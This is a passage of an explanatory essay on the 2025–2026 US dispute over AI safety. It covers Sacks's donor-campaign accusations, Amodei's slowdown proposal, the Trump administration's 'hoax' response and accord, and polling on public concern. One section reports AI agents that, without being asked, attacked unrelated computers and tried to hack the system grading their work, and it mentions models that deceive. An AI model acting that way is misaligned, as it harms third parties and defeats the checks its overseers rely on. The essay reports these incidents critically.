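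Adelstein's other objection to Sacks's theory is stronger. He said most people who worry about AI have fears about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had spent a fortune to make Americans afraid of extinction, it would be odd for Americans to fear mainly something else. Toscano, a conservative critic of Sacks and a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, gave similar examples in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. He urged Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety, who he said had "deep concerns" about AI. Few of these people would see themselves as part of a complex run by effective altruists.

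Others had hinted at a campaign before Sacks. Verdon had spoken of a "decel psyop" in March 2023, and Andreessen had written that some people "are paid to be doomers". But Verdon never said who was behind the psyop, and Andreessen mostly meant individual salaries. Both men also saw faults in the worried people themselves, such as guilt, vanity or a wish for control. Sacks named the donors and a sum of money, and he treated ordinary people who disliked AI as the victims of a campaign.

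An accusation about funding is easier to check than one about guilt, because many of the grants are public. It is also harder to refute than a charge of timidity, which a person can answer by doing something brave. A researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy cannot prove that the grant has had no influence. Adelstein answered that the opinions of rich people are no argument against a risk that many AI developers also take seriously.

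### Sacks's own investments

Critics asked the same question about Sacks's money. Gizmodo joked that he worried about regulatory capture, but not about "his regulatory capture", since he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Craft Ventures had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he became an adviser. But the firm invested in start-ups, and Sacks's main complaint about Anthropic was that state laws hurt start-ups.

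At the end of November, The New York Times published an investigation into Sacks's conflicts of interest. emptywheel (2025) reprinted part of it, in which Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, said that "the tech bros are out of control" and were leading the White House "down the road to perdition". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, defended Sacks, according to LexisNexis' *David Sacks*. Altman wrote, "I am grateful we have him." Sacks had just spent weeks attacking one of OpenAI's main competitors.

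None of this shows that Sacks was wrong about Anthropic or the donors, any more than a grant shows that a researcher is wrong about AI. But a financial interest matters more in his case because he was advising the president on rules that could affect the value of companies like those he had invested in. As an official, he could help bring about looser rules, which a commentator with shares in start-ups can only argue for.

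The donors also had mixed interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety groups, were early investors in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which supported AI safety laws. Their investments are the best evidence of a connection between the company Sacks attacked in October and the network he attacked in November, but they do not show that either man gave to safety groups to make money from Anthropic.

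In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race with China, according to Fortune (2026). By April he had left his post as AI czar, launched his own AI super PAC, and again blamed the Doomer Industrial Complex for the public's dislike of AI.

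## The call for a slowdown in September 2026 and the government's answer

On 12 September 2026, eleven months after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Worry about AI had spread that week well beyond the people who usually argue about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also reported that more than a thousand AI workers had petitioned the American government. The Trump administration mocked the warnings for about two weeks, then signed a safety agreement with Anthropic and five other companies.

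### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought progress would "still seem fast" and said pacing did not mean halting.

Amodei began with the harm that waiting can do, which critics of safetyism say cautious people ignore. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years earlier. He thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

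He gave two reasons for slowing down anyway. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could make it too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had, without being asked, attacked computers unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. The agents did little damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including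 at Anthropic.

In 2023 Andreessen asked how anyone would know that danger was close. Amodei answered with an event that had already happened, which is better evidence than a thought experiment about paperclips. The forecast based on that event is less certain, because it assumes that attackers will improve faster than the people who defend computer networks.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
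2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators matter most, because the other steps depend on them. Rivals that agree to slow down will each be tempted to cheat, and will expect the others to cheat, unless somebody can inspect them all. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

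He disagreed with the people who had wanted a pause in 2023, writing that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Although he runs one of the companies that sped up AI, he now fits Cambridge's definition of a decel quite well, since he thinks AI is moving dangerously fast and wants people to slow it deliberately.

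### Rivals who agreed and an investor who didn't

Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centers, but Musk had also signed the pause letter in 2023. Altman's agreement is more striking because accelerationists had treated him as a victim of the decels when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023.

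After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked the government for a national law that would require companies to test their most advanced models and allow the authorities to block unsafe ones. She also asked the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, wrote that Amodei's essay made a case to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Amodei's three steps do not mention open models, but strict safety standards might discourage them, as many developers had feared California's SB 1047 would.

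Whether a slowdown would concentrate power depends on who has to slow down. Slowing only the leading companies would give their rivals a chance to catch up, which leaders would not normally want, while slowing every company would keep the leaders ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he admitted that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Competition law exists partly to stop big companies from agreeing to hold back. A reader can therefore believe that Amodei is sincere and still want somebody other than the companies to set the limits.

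### "The whole thing is a hoax"

The day before the essay appeared, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump had said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. On Monday 14 September, Trump went much further in a series of posts. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the "Hoax Buster", and wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments.

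The same day, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Calling something a hoax is a harsher accusation than calling it a cult, because a hoaxer knows the story is false. Basu also reported that, the week before, Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Verdon had used the same word in March 2023 for what he saw as a campaign of pessimism by decels.

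Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. The question is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory of regulatory capture, in which Anthropic wants rules because they would cripple its competitors. If the rules would hurt the companies that ask for them, the simplest explanation is that the executives are worried.

Later that month, someone leaked the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In it the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning is therefore only weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though people who invent a scare to make money don't usually repeat it to potential investors.

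### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, attacked effective altruism, the movement that e/acc began by parodying. Its account @DoWCTO, named after the department's chief technology officer, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, telling Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

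A second post followed on 16 September, according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion article in Imperial College London's student newspaper. The post showed Trump with his fist raised in front of the Pentagon, with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur attributes it only to an account "linked to the Department of War". The account was probably @DoWCTO again, because Gold (2026) published a screenshot from that account the next day in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Gold wrote that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

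The department had its own dispute with Anthropic. Two days before Amodei's essay, the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed a widely shared warning by an Anthropic researcher and confirmed that 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

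"Effective altruism" is the movement's own name for itself, and it sounds like praise. The department turned it into an insult by presenting it as the opposite of "Americanism". This implied that the movement was disloyal, as Nathan Leamer had suggested of Bernie Sanders when he attacked him for talking to Chinese experts. Michael's "deep-rooted ideology" conflicts with Trump's "hoax", because people who hold an ideology deeply are not making it up. Some people who warn about AI may be believers and others frauds, but neither man said which were which.

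The label also fitted its targets badly. Scribner reports that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but that Amodei has not called himself an effective altruist. Musk and Altman aren't usually counted as effective altruists either. The department accused effective altruists of endangering the American lead in AI, but they had helped to pay for it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI.

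The movement was nevertheless a convenient target. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of its members leaned left. Most were also young, white, male and highly educated, and some have argued for open borders. Voters who worry about AI but dislike such people and views may come to see the worry as part of a politics they reject. Forlini thinks officials intended this effect because they wanted to discredit the anxiety before it "hardens into legislation".

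If so, the attempt does not seem to have worked quickly. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she believes that hostility to AI grew during the campaign. We can't tell from a single poll whether the posts backfired, because people had also just heard about Coxon's resignation and the swarm of agents. But most of the people who shared the fear could not have been effective altruists, since Peter Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), puts the movement's size in the tens of thousands.

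Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, was answering the "Americanism" post. He mentioned an internal White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", presumably because some of them give money to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. He replied that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the memo, but it doesn't show whether the movement is right about AI.

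By then "doomer" was familiar enough for CNN to use it in a headline, "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official". The phrase plays on "OK, boomer", which young people say to dismiss older people's opinions. The headline can still confuse readers who have not followed the dispute. A summary of the story in Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, which reads as if a machine wrote it, presented the official as the doomer and as "echoing the sentiments" of Amodei.

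### Critics on the left

Some critics of effective altruism disliked Trump as much as they disliked the movement. In *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation), Futrelle (2026) agreed with the president that effective altruism was a bad creed but thought its excesses were "far worse" than doomerism. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic), Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

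The Department of War and Gyauch-Lewis thus attacked the same movement for nearly opposite reasons. The department thought effective altruists would hold the technology industry back, while Gyauch-Lewis thought they gave the industry's richest men an excuse. Both could cite examples, since Dustin Moskovitz paid for much of the research on AI risk and Sam Bankman-Fried used the movement's ideas to explain why he was getting rich.

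Mathur was more interested in what regulation might do than in who believed what. He noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, stood to make a fortune when the company sold shares, and that Tallinn had defended the investment by saying he was "terrified AI will kill us all". Mathur was inclined to believe him. But Mathur suspected that people who help create a regulator will get a seat on it, and that the surviving companies could become so large and connected that the government would have to rescue them if they failed. Andreessen, with whom Mathur has little else in common, made the same argument about the banks after 2008.

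### The accord of 29 September

Trump kept up his attacks for another week. On 21 September he said that robots would not attack people any time soon and promised to go faster, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). On 29 September he met the heads of the companies at the White House and announced an agreement on safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The text also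 mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Huang, who had taken Trump's call about the hoax two weeks earlier, sat beside him and said "safety is how trust is earned". In Paris the year before, Vance had contrasted safety with building things.

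On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Yudkowsky and others had used "superintelligence" for years to describe the machine they feared, though Trump may have liked the phrase because it sounded grand.

On the first day of self-policing, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Outside evaluators might have helped in a case like this if they could tell someone beyond the company. Amodei's plan would have them report incidents. A promise to hire auditors is worth much less if the auditors report only to the executives who dismissed the earlier warnings.

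### Whether the labels predicted the policy

The administration called the fear of AI a hoax and, unsurprisingly, did not slow AI down. But Trump's posts alone would not have led readers to expect the agreement on audits that came fifteen days after he declared war on the hoax. Four layers of controls would be unnecessary if the danger did not exist.

| What Anthropic asked for in September | What the administration did that month |
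|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every leading AI company | Obtained promises of outside evaluators and audits from six companies |
| Limits on how fast the leading companies advance | Set no limits and promised to go faster |
| A national law that requires testing and lets officials block unsafe models | Left "laws or regulations" as a possibility |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Rejected an international slowdown, but set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

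The hotline resulted from a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei later praised it. It is a small step, but it required American officials to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials, much as Sanders had done.

Divisions within the administration are part of the explanation. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported on 15 September that officials had quietly split over whether to rein in AI, even as Trump called the danger a hoax. The people who posted pictures of Trump and the Pentagon may not have been the ones who negotiated with the companies.

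Trump's interests explain the government's answer better than the labels do. Basu lists what attracted him to AI, including a race that America was winning against China, a booming stock market and huge new data centers that he could point to. Forlini adds that officials feared a slowdown could bring share prices down. A president with those aims has good reason to refuse a slowdown and to want a document that reassures a frightened public, so long as it places little burden on the companies. On this reading, the insults and the accord served the same purpose, and neither depended on what Trump thought about extinction.

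Trump's description of the accord also fits this reading. On 14 September he ruled out any "guardrails" except a strong and smart president. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, he vowed not to "stifle" AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". These remarks are compatible if guardrails are laws that companies must obey and self-policing means keeping voluntary promises.

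The accord mentions "laws or regulations", so binding rules could follow. Whether they do, and how strict they are, will be better evidence of the administration's policy than the names Trump has called the people who asked for them. Strict rules would mean the administration had acted on much of what it called a hoax. If there are no rules, or companies can meet them without changing anything, the September posts will have been a fair guide to its policy.

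At the end of November, Amodei disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wrote in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own, but he thought it was time to go further and outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself. He still thought stopping AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

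## What is known about the motives of people who urge caution

The hostile words imply motives that should have observable effects. People who dislike technology would probably oppose it in other fields too, and companies that urge caution for profit would support rules that hurt their rivals. If caution came from a fearful temperament, psychological tests should show it. If donors' money had caused the public's fear, that fear should have grown with their spending. There is some evidence on all four motives, though much of it comes from small or self-selected groups.

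### Hostility to technology

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 researchers in alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", according to the company's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Most of them were probably decels by Cambridge Dictionary's definition. But the question did not separate people who want a complete stop from people who want a slower pace, as Berg, who worked on the survey, later conceded. AE Studio also found its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers may worry more about AI than other researchers do.

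People can want AI to slow down without disliking it. The researchers generally rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might also make AI more capable. They did not see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible, but wrongly predicted that their colleagues would. People in the field thus overestimated its hostility to progress, and strangers on Twitter could easily do the same.

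The movement's spending is a better guide to its views on technology outside AI. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a fund of at least $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. For years it had also funded campaigns to let developers build more housing. The fund is meant to end the same stagnation that Andreessen complains about. Such spending might be partly meant to improve the donor's reputation, but a donor that hated technology would be unlikely to fund more of it.

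Some critics fault these circles for helping to advance AI. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, from June 2024, Torres argued that no group had done more to speed up the race to build AGI. Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped to found an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, and Hassabis then asked Thiel to fund their new company, DeepMind. Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind the following year, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001 included among its topics "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself.

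Landau-Taylor (2025) made the same charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium, a magazine about politics and institutions. He adds that AI companies recruited at effective altruist conferences from 2015, with the full support of the movement's leaders. In 2013 he had asked two leading rationalists whether their warnings might inspire people to build what they feared. Both said this was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the warnings were worth the risk.

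Torres goes too far in suggesting that there would probably be no race without the doomers. Researchers at Google created the design behind today's chatbots in 2017, and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to develop it. But people who hate a technology don't usually invest in it or find staff for it, so the history is strong evidence that hatred of the technology isn't the doomers' motive. Torres argues that many doomers thought somebody would build AGI eventually, and that it might as well be them. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain, which accuses them of arrogance rather than hostility to technology.

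The history may also explain the complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum that members seldom discussed slowing AI down. Some had friends or jobs at the companies that would have to slow down.

### Power and profit

People who urge caution might want to control AI even if they don't dislike it. Landau-Taylor thinks a delay would help hardly anyone except those who want control. He argues that American institutions are getting worse, so the government would probably handle superintelligence less well in 2032 than in 2027. He writes that slowing down becomes coherent if "you plan to take power personally, and need more time to do it".

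Extra time can be useful even under a bad government, because researchers can use it to learn how models behave and how to test them. That was Amodei's reason for wanting another year or two. Someone can doubt that this would be enough without concluding that Amodei wants to rule.

AE Studio's survey included questions about liberty, such as how far people resist government control. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it, with a wide spread of views in both groups. So a desire for control doesn't seem typical of the researchers, although people who wanted power might not admit it in a survey. Researchers' liberty scores also predicted their answers about a pause better than any other trait did. Those who cared least about liberty were probably the keenest on a pause, which would fit a weaker version of Verdon's theory, that people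 who mind government control less are more willing to accept it to prevent a disaster.

Some people in these circles gained considerable power. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw much of Open Philanthropy's giving, joined OpenAI's board after the foundation's 2017 grant to the company. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI with her brother Dario and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky gave up his seat because of the conflict of interest. As Landau-Taylor points out, one household had influence over both a leading AI company and much of the money for people who warn about AI. That is a good reason to want independent checks on the company and the funding, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky or Amodei took up the cause to gain power.

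Companies' motives are easier to examine because their positions on particular rules are often public. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which is what Andreessen's "bootleggers" would want. OpenAI and Meta later opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

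Anthropic took a middle course on that bill. In a July 2024 letter, it asked Wiener to narrow the state's power to act against a company before a disaster happened. He accepted many of its suggestions, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A company that wanted regulation to crush its rivals would ask for strict rules that it could afford to follow and they could not. When faced with an actual bill, these companies mostly asked for lighter rules or none, which looks more like an ordinary dislike of regulation. Altman's early proposal may have been sincere, or he may have wanted to look responsible while any law was still far off. Anthropic's request in September 2026 is harder to dismiss as public relations, because the company asked for a law that would let officials block its own models. But as with California's SB 53, Anthropic could still gain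 if its rivals found the rules harder to meet.

Profit is unlikely to be the motive of most people who urge caution. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey worked at universities and non-profits as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Those at the companies may own shares, which would probably lose value if governments slowed AI down.

### Fear as a temperament

The survey gives more support to the idea that cautious people are anxious. Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions strongly, and the gap was larger than for any other trait. Fewer than 15 per cent of either group had a strong taste for risk. AE Studio suggested that these traits may help draw people to the two movements.

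But the effective altruists in the survey did not work on alignment, and on average they considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. A trait they share with alignment researchers can't explain why only the researchers took up AI. Both groups were also more outgoing and more open to new ideas than average, and many leaders of alignment organizations were extremely optimistic by temperament. One would expect people who simply fear anything new to answer differently.

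Among the general public, the connection between anxiety and attitudes to AI is weak. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave personality tests to 298 American adults and asked them what they thought of AI. Neurotic people were not significantly more negative about it, though older, less agreeable and more conspiracy-minded people were. All the traits in the study, together with age and gender, explained only 14 per cent of the differences in attitude. A Japanese study from December 2025, *GAAIS-J*, found that neurotic people tended to be more negative about generative AI, but the correlation was only 0.14, which means neuroticism accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences.

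Both studies concerned AI in general, and someone can enjoy using a chatbot while fearing what later systems might do. Research on "P(doom)", the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, is more relevant. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which less neurotic and less lonely people had more favorable views of AI's large-scale effects. Loneliness may make people gloomy about AI in particular, or about the future as a whole.

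Attitudes to risk seem to matter too. In November 2023 Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues asked nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a scale from 1 to 10, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*. The researchers also measured risk aversion with questions about lotteries. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* reports that women's greater scepticism came partly from their attitudes to risk and partly from their exposure to AI's effects.

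A person can dislike a risk without misjudging it. Suppose two people can each have either $1,000 or a coin toss that pays $2,200 for heads and nothing for tails. Both understand the odds equally well, but the one who takes the $1,000 would mind losing more. In the same way, a cautious person and a bold one could agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still want different policies. Temperament would then explain the bold person's opinion as much as the cautious one's.

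People can also change their estimates of the danger much faster than their personalities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard that March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that unrestrained AI would wipe out humanity or leave it almost powerless. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and none raised them.

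The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, so the figures are weak evidence about other people. A persuasive speaker can mislead newcomers as well as inform them, and the experts' answers give some reason to suspect that this speaker misled them. But the newcomers were no more neurotic when they left than when they arrived, so something they heard must have changed their minds.

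### Donor money and public opinion

Weiss-Blatt's map of organizations shows that a few donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, but it does not show how much they have changed people's beliefs. In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists wrongly predicted that other members would rate AI risk and existential risk as the most promising causes. The movement's funding matched this prediction better than it matched members' actual preferences. This supports Weiss-Blatt's description of the money as "top down" and suggests that years of such funding had not persuaded ordinary members to share the donors' priorities.

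Donors may also affect which questions researchers ask. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers about the risk of extinction and has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement had influenced how the survey framed that risk. Grace answered that it was important to know whether AI researchers were worried about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask them. Surveys by pollsters with no ties to the movement are one way to check for such influence.

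Five surveys of randomly chosen Americans, by the Pew Research Center, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all found more people negative about AI than positive (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, between Amodei's call for a slowdown and the White House accord, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

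| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% see more harm than good | 9% see more good than harm |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
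| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI extremely bad for society | 2% call it extremely good |

Many of these people worry about jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup survey in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade, and only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He could picture, without needing a billionaire to suggest it, driverless trucks doing his job on the interstate day and night.

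But fear of losing control of AI is also common. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half wanted competing with China to be a high priority. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

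Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. That weakens Adelstein's argument, made against Sacks, that ordinary people don't share the billionaires' fears. But people are more likely to worry about human survival when a question mentions it, and someone can be somewhat concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. This may be why PsyPost reported that most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse.

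Polls don't show why people hold their views, but the timing of changes offers some hints. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. The open letters of 2023 made headlines in that period, which fits Sacks's theory, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT, which could also explain the rise. Over the next three years the donors kept spending, but the figure hardly moved and was 52 per cent again in 2026.

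The warnings of September 2026 made little visible difference to the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, which had already been 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer "not sure". Gallup's question gives a different trend from Pew's. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. A good theory of what causes public worry would have to explain both trends.

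Sacks blamed donors for the gap between American and Chinese opinion of AI. But Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. A campaign aimed at Americans can't explain most of that pattern, though some of the same donors pay for work in Europe. Masad's March 2023 suggestion that people who already live comfortably have less to gain from new technology fits it better.

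Measuring the donors' influence would require comparing people who had seen the campaigns with similar people who had not. The Harvard event suggests that such a study would find some effect, at least on newcomers. But advocates on every side, including the industry's super PACs, pay to change people's minds, and their success doesn't show whether their claims are true.

### When a motive matters

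Even people who avoid the genetic fallacy must often decide whether to take someone's word, because they have no argument to examine. For example, an employee may warn of a danger inside a company that outsiders can't inspect. The warning deserves more weight the less likely the employee would be to give it if there were no danger.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a witness with nothing to gain warns you about it. She warns about 90 per cent of dangerous systems and, by mistake, 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of a thousand such systems, she would warn about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of her warnings would be right, so her warning should raise your estimate to 50 per cent.

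Suppose instead that the witness is a man who makes money from warnings. He would also warn you with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real, but with a probability of 0.8 if it were not. He warns about 90 of the dangerous systems and 720 of the safe ones. Only 90 of his 810 warnings are right, so a warning from him should raise your estimate to only about 11 per cent. The woman is nine times as likely to warn you about a dangerous system as about a safe one, but he is only slightly more likely to.

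If you trusted the man at first and then found out how he earned his living, your estimate should fall from 50 per cent to about 11. It should not fall below the 10 per cent you started with, because even a witness who gave the same warning about every system would leave your estimate at 10. Similarly, if Sacks could prove that donors had paid for every warning about AI, people would have less reason to believe the warnings but no new evidence that AI was safe.

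The same test applies to investors who say there is no danger. A disinterested expert might reassure you with a probability of 0.9 if an AI system were safe and 0.1 if it were dangerous. If you had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent, her reassurance should lower your estimate to about 1 per cent. An investor in AI companies might reassure you with a probability of 0.9 if the system were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous, which should lower your estimate only to 9 per cent. Andreessen's investments are therefore a reason to give his word less weight, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. Nor are they a reason to discount his argument about licences and start-ups, which anyone can check.

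The number of independent witnesses matters as well as their honesty. If a second disinterested witness examined the system separately and gave the same warning, your estimate should rise from 50 to 90 per cent, but it should stay at 50 if she was only repeating what the first had told her. The shared donors on Weiss-Blatt's map are a reason to count fewer independent witnesses, but not to count only one. *Survey of AI safety*, which questioned leaders of work on existential risk, reports the impression that they held a wide range of views.

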